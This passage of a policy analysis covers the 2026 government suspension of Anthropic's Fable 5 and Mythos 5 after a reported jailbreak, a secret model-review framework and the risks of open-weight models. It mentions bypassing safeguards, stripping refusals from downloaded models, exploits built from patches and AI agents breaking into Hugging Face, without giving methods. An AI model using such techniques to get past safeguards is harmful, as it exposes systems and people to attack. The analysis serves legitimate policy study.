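Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight other models on the single exploit, and all of them, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

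This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the method is harmless, because a prompt that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that the other models would miss. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart, but it ran the comparison itself and badly needed the models back. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were extremely strong.

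On 26 June the government approved a partial return of Mythos 5. Over 100 US companies and federal agencies got it back, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days before the shutdown and was offline for 19 days.

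Anthropic added a classifier to block Amazon's method and made several promises. It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, and its engineers will help test both. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share reports on attackers before publishing them. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

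This partly continues nearly two years of joint testing, but it goes further than the executive order, which covers only hacking. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model is a significant enough advance to qualify.

### Export controls applied to a chatbot

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued it.

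That law lets the Commerce Department "inform" a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular activity, if the department finds that the activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly often to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and public rules have often followed. It is unclear how Amazon's finding about software flaws would meet the weapons condition, and outsiders can only guess without seeing the letter.

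The earlier letters concerned particular buyers, but the June directive covered every foreign national, or roughly 96% of humanity. Export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A laboratory can follow this rule by checking the identity documents of 50 engineers, but Anthropic said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people.

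It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. The weights stayed on the host's computers, and users received only answers. The Commerce Department had held for years that renting out computing power over a network is not an export. It could argue that a model's answers, or the use of the model, are different, but it did not do so publicly.

Using export law also produced an odd restriction, because it sorts people by nationality whether or not nationality has much to do with the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), found it absurd to keep Britain from using the best American models while favouring exports of advanced chips to China. The most obvious explanation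 for using export law is that it was the quickest tool available.

### Whether the suspension was justified

The administration said it feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. This fear was reasonable because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had reportedly bypassed those safeguards within days of the launch. Officials could not have known that evening how far the method would go. A suspension was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

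Anthropic had also spent the spring warning that this class of model was dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

The government may also have tried persuasion. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

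Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objects to the process, which it wants Congress to set out in a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Anthropic published its statement on 12 June, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks.

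The last argument is right about jailbreaks, but it depends on the government treating every model the same way. Officials may have been stricter with Mythos because a narrow weakness in its safeguards could matter more than the same weakness in a less capable model's. The government did not explain its decision, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell which standard it had applied.

Some people suspected that the June directive was revenge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Ball said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

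Two weeks later the administration restrained OpenAI as well, which makes revenge a less convincing explanation for its order to Anthropic. But it asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, and the quarrel with Anthropic may have influenced that choice.

The suspension also had drawbacks for national security. Companies that had been using the models to find and repair flaws had to stop. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the directive would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. It did give them a reason to leave, since it barred foreign staff at Anthropic from using a model they might have helped to build.

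### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead, it began with about 20 partners, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

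People involved described the government's role differently. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information, cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A White House official later denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

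These accounts can all be true if officials could object to a customer or a launch date and OpenAI had decided to comply. OpenAI was probably free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models.

OpenAI called the preview a short-term step. According to Fortune (2026), it said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" and was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

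The government's role then seemed to grow. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people who said the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reposts the article, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI previously made that choice through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The executive order had described the choice of companies as a joint decision.

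That same week, the White House launched the clearinghouse the order had called for, where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse gives officials a practical reason to care who gets a model first. If three partners scan the same library while nobody scans the software that runs water plants, much of the head start is wasted. A government can see such gaps better than a single AI company can, if it has staff who understand the software.

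Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had hired none of the experts they now needed, and he called the resulting system "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported. Khan has a political reason to be critical, but any regulator of AI would face the staffing problem he describes.

### The unpublished framework

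A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

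The administration decided not to publish the framework, although the executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmarks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the order does not require publication either.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. A company whose model is slightly behind the best would struggle to tell whether it should contact the government. Models with downloadable weights are exempt.

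During the review of up to 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Several officials from different parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. That makes it harder for one agency to favour a company, but a developer with a complaint may not know who made the decision.

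Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a late version makes sense, since results from an early one may not apply to the product. But by then the company may already have used the model internally for months. Nolan notes that an unreleased model took part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The limits on employees' access would reduce that kind of risk only during the review.

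Criticism came from people who usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, complained that only tech companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's approach. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rulebook to be published in September.

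Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had already sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October. One question this leaves open, Conner (2026) writes in Lawfare, is whether a company may share its models with foreign governments. If not, AISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, could lose early access.

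OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, giving Daybreak organisations access before other customers, as the framework describes. But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, because Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking. The staged release is therefore poor evidence of how much control the government now has.

### "De facto licensing"

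*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together did. In its account, the administration sets the standards for new models, influences who gets early access and decides when the models can be released to the public. Companies comply, it argues, because the suspension of Fable 5 serves as a threat.

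The centre accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry is how a president could use this power in secret. It imagines the White House choosing the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the government has not published a list of partners.

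*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June. The agreement across party lines makes the charge harder to dismiss as partisan, but it adds little evidence because both organisations rely on the same two cases.

"De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed its plans and waited for approval. Whether the term also describes the releases since August depends on how officials use a document that few people have read. There is less evidence that a company would face consequences for releasing a model without approval. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the directive followed a reported jailbreak, so the case does not show what would happen to a company that ignored the framework.

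### How a licence set out in law would differ

A licensing law could give officials much the same power over releases and still change how they use it.

| | Practice in 2026 | What a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Classified benchmarks, and a framework known mainly through leaks | A public threshold and procedure, with secret test questions |
| Reasons | A letter without specific details, then verbal evidence | Written findings, with any classified evidence open to cleared company staff |
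| Appeal | Private negotiation | A prompt hearing, then a court |
| Equal treatment | An order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI | The same test and powers for every covered model |
| Speed | Access cut off within hours; broad access after 12 and 19 days | A fixed deadline, probably longer than 19 days |

A better explanation from officials would probably have helped most in June, when Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the directive. If officials had identified the report in a letter and explained why they took it so seriously, the company could have addressed their concern. Secrecy did little to protect the public, because Amazon's researchers already knew the method and Anthropic had seen a demonstration of it.

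If the directive was based on the 2018 law, Anthropic had few legal options, because that law exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agency actions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but such a case could easily take longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, so an appeal would matter more in a longer dispute. The company would also be suing officials whose goodwill it needs.

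Equal treatment is harder to achieve by law. A statute can require the same test for everyone, but officials would still have to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and they could be harsher on a company they disliked. Publishing decisions would at least let companies compare their cases with earlier ones. Foreign customers might gain little, because Congress could well keep the practice of serving American organisations first.

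The improvised system was fairly fast. Officials acted on the Amazon report within days and cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks, while some licensing proposals would take months. But nobody could plan around it. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 did not know on 12 June whether it would be without the model for a weekend or a year.

A statute might also have prevented the suspension. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that lets a model find flaws that a small, cheap model can also exploit would almost certainly not meet that standard. If the government had stronger evidence than Anthropic has described, it would have had to put that evidence in writing.

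## Models whose weights anyone can download

In June 2026, the US government could take Fable 5 off the market within hours. The same order would have much less effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November and cannot recall downloaded copies.

When someone runs a model on their own machines, the developer can't cut off their access or see what they ask. The user can also ignore updates. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak in Fable 5, it added a classifier for every user at once. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of Kimi, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

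Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals with further training, though some won't need to. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi did not refuse any of the institute's hacking tasks.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's test score and look back to the first closed model that scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends partly on when it is measured.

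The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing weights, the strongest downloadable model would still be available.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

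In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its figures for hacking in *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's figure for general ability and Mozilla's own estimate of the lag in the length of tasks that models can complete.

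| Source and date | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Mozilla, September | General ability | Average lag on Epoch's index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | A 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
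| Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Attacks on better-protected networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of Kimi's weights |

All these figures are rough. Epoch based some models' scores on only a few tests, and AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance. Developers may also have had stronger private models before they released anything.

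A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. That month, it scored 32.2% overall in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test in that assessment measures whether a model can build a complete attack when given a known flaw (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

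Forecasts of when the gap will close have been inaccurate. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against judging every generation of models by one set of tests, since each test reflects the time when it was made.

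### How long an access restriction lasts

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and 148 days later anyone could download Kimi, a model that did about as well in AISI's new tests. Against attacks of the kind tested, the restriction was useful for about five months. Each successful attack with Kimi cost AISI about $42, Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

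Restricting each new model keeps people who rely on downloadable models a few months behind, which helps defenders who can use the newer ones. At their current rate of repair, though, open-source maintainers could clear only a small part of their backlog in that time. The delay helps a small hospital much less if it will still be running the same software next year.

### Which controls remain

| Control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
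|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers who agree to testing or whose government requires it | Developers in other countries |
| Staged release | Early users, while the developer is the only host | Everyone who downloads the weights later |
| Filtering of training data | Everyone who uses the model, even after retraining it | People who can supply the missing information themselves |
| Conditions on hosting companies | Customers who rent access to the model | People who run it on their own machines |
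| Limits on large-scale computing | Developers of large models, and groups that need many chips to run one | Users of small models, and anyone with a small job |

Tests before release have to be stricter for open-weight models. Testers can judge a hosted model with its safeguards on, but they should assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's refusals. OpenAI made this assumption when it tested its gpt-oss models in 2025, before publishing their weights.

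Staged release, in which a developer opens hosted access before publishing the weights, gives testers time, though so far not much. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, the same interval as for Kimi K3. Government testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July, while its weights were still private. Their comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 came out 34 days after the weights, too late for anyone to delay the release in response.

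*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the American review framework exempts open-weight models. The government would therefore not review the models that nobody can withdraw after release, though it reviews those that a company could. The exemption is easier to defend while open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would be outside the framework anyway. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials may review an open-weight model later if its abilities jump, but by then people will already have copies.

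Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data can last longer than training it to refuse, because the model never learns the material. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it that material much better than models with ordinary safeguards did, but it could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model that understands how to fix software has learned most of what it needs to attack software.

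Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). AISI's later results suggest that the reduction was small, or that the model would have been stronger than Mythos 5 without it.

Hosting companies can influence how people use even downloadable models, because most people will rent access to the largest ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the class of 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would fill the memory of about 38 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A government could require such hosts to check customers, keep logs and run classifiers. State hackers could avoid these controls by buying their own chips,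 and other users could avoid them by running smaller models on a laptop.

Liability could push hosts in the same direction. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that sells a service built on a downloaded model could be liable for defects. Product liability will not deter criminals who run the model themselves.

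The United States has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The purchasing limits keep the models out of government offices, but misuse there was never the main worry.

### What people gain from open weights

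Researchers can look inside an open-weight model and alter it, which some safety research requires. AISI does some of this research. Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines and rely on a model that no company can change or withdraw. The suspension of Fable 5 made such models more attractive.

Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

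Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives examples from communities that large companies have little reason to serve. A New Zealand broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

These benefits are real, but the usefulness of a cassava model that fits on a phone is little reason to publish a model that can break into company networks. The arguments from research and competition apply more directly to the largest models. Even for those models, weights alone are of limited use to researchers, since none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined came with enough information about its training data to meet the standard definition of open-source AI.

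### The argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights can make AI less safe. Most countries cannot train a leading model. According to research he cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. If countries that cannot train a leading model also cannot download one, they have to send their data to a foreign provider or find another source.

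Gomes expects that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, employees will use AI tools their organisations have not approved, countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and some users will move to suppliers outside Western rules. Each of these shifts would make AI use harder to supervise.

His evidence for this is indirect. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around bans at work, but the tools were not necessarily open-weight models. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, which is evidence about hardware controls. A closer comparison is his example from the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and largely failed because people could copy the code.

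Gomes would move control from the weights to the chips that run them. New chips would produce signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying. That last rule undermines his case for openness, because a model that runs only on approved machines lacks the openness that attracts countries worried about foreign control to downloadable models.

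He concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel some of the gain. He also concedes that older chips would fall outside his system for years. Because governments could use controls in chips to watch legitimate research or cut off people they dislike, he wants several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Irreversible release and added risk

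The opposing argument is that a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that would cause $20 billion of harm if anyone could download it. The expected harm is $1 billion. If six months of hosted use would reveal the ability half the time, waiting would avoid $500 million of that expected harm. If the delay costs users $300 million ($50 million a month), the developer should wait. The same uncertainty matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it when the danger becomes clear.

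This calculation changes if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Most of the harm would then happen anyway, and the $300 million delay would achieve little. Many researchers therefore ask about a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor first describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open-weight models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence that releasing the model adds to the risk, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states any assumptions. This rules out weak arguments, such as objecting to a model because it repeats facts that anyone can find in a library. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June when it defended Fable 5 by showing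 that other models could find the same flaws.

How much Kimi K3.1 Pro adds depends heavily on which model the assessor compares it with. It adds little compared with Mythos 5, but few people could use Mythos 5. It adds more compared with GLM-5.3, which was already available to download and, on Epoch's index, was slightly behind the best closed models of April.

Small additions can also accumulate. If each release makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its contribution modest, yet after ten releases attackers will be about 2.6 times as effective. A regulator could track the total increase by also measuring each release against a fixed starting point, such as the models available in January 2026.

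### Societal resilience

Societal resilience protects people whichever model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to licensing, while Goemans and colleagues recommend it as a complement to controls on models and companies. It is most valuable against attacks that use open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation.

Screening DNA orders is a good example. A person who gets a dangerous biological design from a model still has to make it, and many researchers order DNA from specialist companies. Those companies can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. The check is equally useful whether the design came from Fable, Kimi or a textbook. Many companies screen voluntarily, but a single careless supplier leaves a gap.

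Screening programs need updating too. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the programs missed many of them. After their makers improved them, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive, institutions have some time to adapt. Using that time to build defences would then be more useful than trying to keep AI capabilities scarce.

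This reasoning is more convincing for ordinary businesses than for attackers. A hospital has to train staff, check the law and replace old systems before it changes how it works, while a criminal group can try a new model on the day of its release. Resilience also costs money that the people who would benefit from it may not have. Some harms, such as a new pandemic, would be terrible even in a well-prepared country.

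Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive it. This can help attackers, because a model can work out the flaw from the change. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this with fixes for the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

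A wave of serious software flaws in October 2026, which some called "Black October", strained emergency teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks this looks like "the system working", because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it. That will be much harder for a hospital if its scanner still runs ten-year-old software that the manufacturer no longer updates.
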